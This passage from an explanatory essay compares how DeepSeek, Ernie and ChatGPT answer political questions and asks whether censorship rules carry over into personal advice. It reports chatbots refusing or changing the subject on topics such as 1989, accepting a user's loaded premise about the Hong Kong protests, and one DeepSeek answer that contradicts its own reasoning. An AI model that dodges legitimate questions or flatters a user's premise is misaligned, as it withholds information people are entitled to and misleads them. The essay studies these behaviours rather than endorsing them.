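The refusals are the clearest sign of a rule. A model trained only on patriotic accounts of 1989 would repeat them, but it would be unlikely to change the subject. On trade, which is less sensitive, DeepSeek and Ernie answered much as ChatGPT did. If the difference keeps shrinking as the subject moves away from the state, little of it may remain in answers to family questions, such as one about a mother-in-law. This is a guess, because Zhang asked only political questions.

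The chatbots also differed in how readily they accepted a question's premise. ChatGPT described economic harm when asked how the 2019 Hong Kong protests had damaged the economy, and a democratic awakening when asked how they had advanced democracy. The Chinese chatbots condemned the protests in response to both questions. They were more willing to contradict the user on this subject, but this is weak evidence that they would also contradict someone who blames a friend for a quarrel.

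The other audit found that DeepSeek's answers partly conflict with the Chinese government's views. For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and the French model Mistral in March 2025 to rate six world leaders and several countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than the other models did, but it placed him slightly below neutral on human rights and consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above him. Of the places it rated, it put Taiwan and Japan highest and China near the bottom with Russia.

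Chinese regulators are unlikely to have chosen that order. Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek inherited it from training text that includes a lot of Western reporting, and their comparison of languages supports this. DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o showed a broadly similar pattern across languages, although it rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek did. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so it does not have to meet the standard there. The shared pattern therefore probably comes from the training text, while the rules are a more likely reason for DeepSeek's higher ratings of Xi.

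One of DeepSeek's answers is odder than either explanation would predict. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should avoid commenting on Xi's domestic policies, but its final answer included a promise to "resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". Chang and colleagues treat the reasoning as direct evidence of a guardrail. It may be, but a model that had learned caution from many training examples could write the same words without any explicit instruction.

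### Whether the rules reach personal advice

There is no direct evidence that political rules affect advice about bosses, parents or quarrels. Neither audit covered these topics, and none of the advice comparisons described earlier tested the same model with and without political tuning.

Whether the standard is likely to affect a model's advice about family life depends on how the company complies. A filter that blocks forbidden words would leave advice about a mother-in-law unchanged. But the standard's 90 percent requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering, and one suggested way to meet it is fine-tuning on safety examples, which changes the model itself. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a lean introduced by training partly carried over to new questions, though a lean might spread from one public issue to another without affecting advice about family life.

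Instructions from governments and developers are most likely to affect a model's advice when a private dispute touches public order. For example, an employee whose boss has not paid anyone for three months might ask whether to confront him alone or organise the team to protest outside the office. A model trained to avoid undermining social stability could recommend a private conversation or a formal complaint instead of a protest. That would look like deference to the boss, even though the model might support confronting him alone as firmly as an American model would.

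DeepSeek's strictness about institutional dilemmas in Mandarin may be an effect of this kind, though it could also reflect ordinary disapproval of corruption. Haslett and colleagues' results on homosexuality suggest that the rules have not made Chinese models broadly conservative. Won and Hu's results on confrontation suggest that the rules have not made the models broadly conciliatory either, although Won and Hu's averages could hide an effect that appears only in Chinese.

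Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the political rules influence personal advice. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer the political questions the original avoided. Researchers could ask both versions, in Chinese, about the product launch, the unpaid wages and the job abroad. If the advice differed only on the wages, the political rules would probably have little influence on personal advice. If it differed on all three, researchers would need a further control, because the retraining could have changed the advice for reasons unrelated to censorship.
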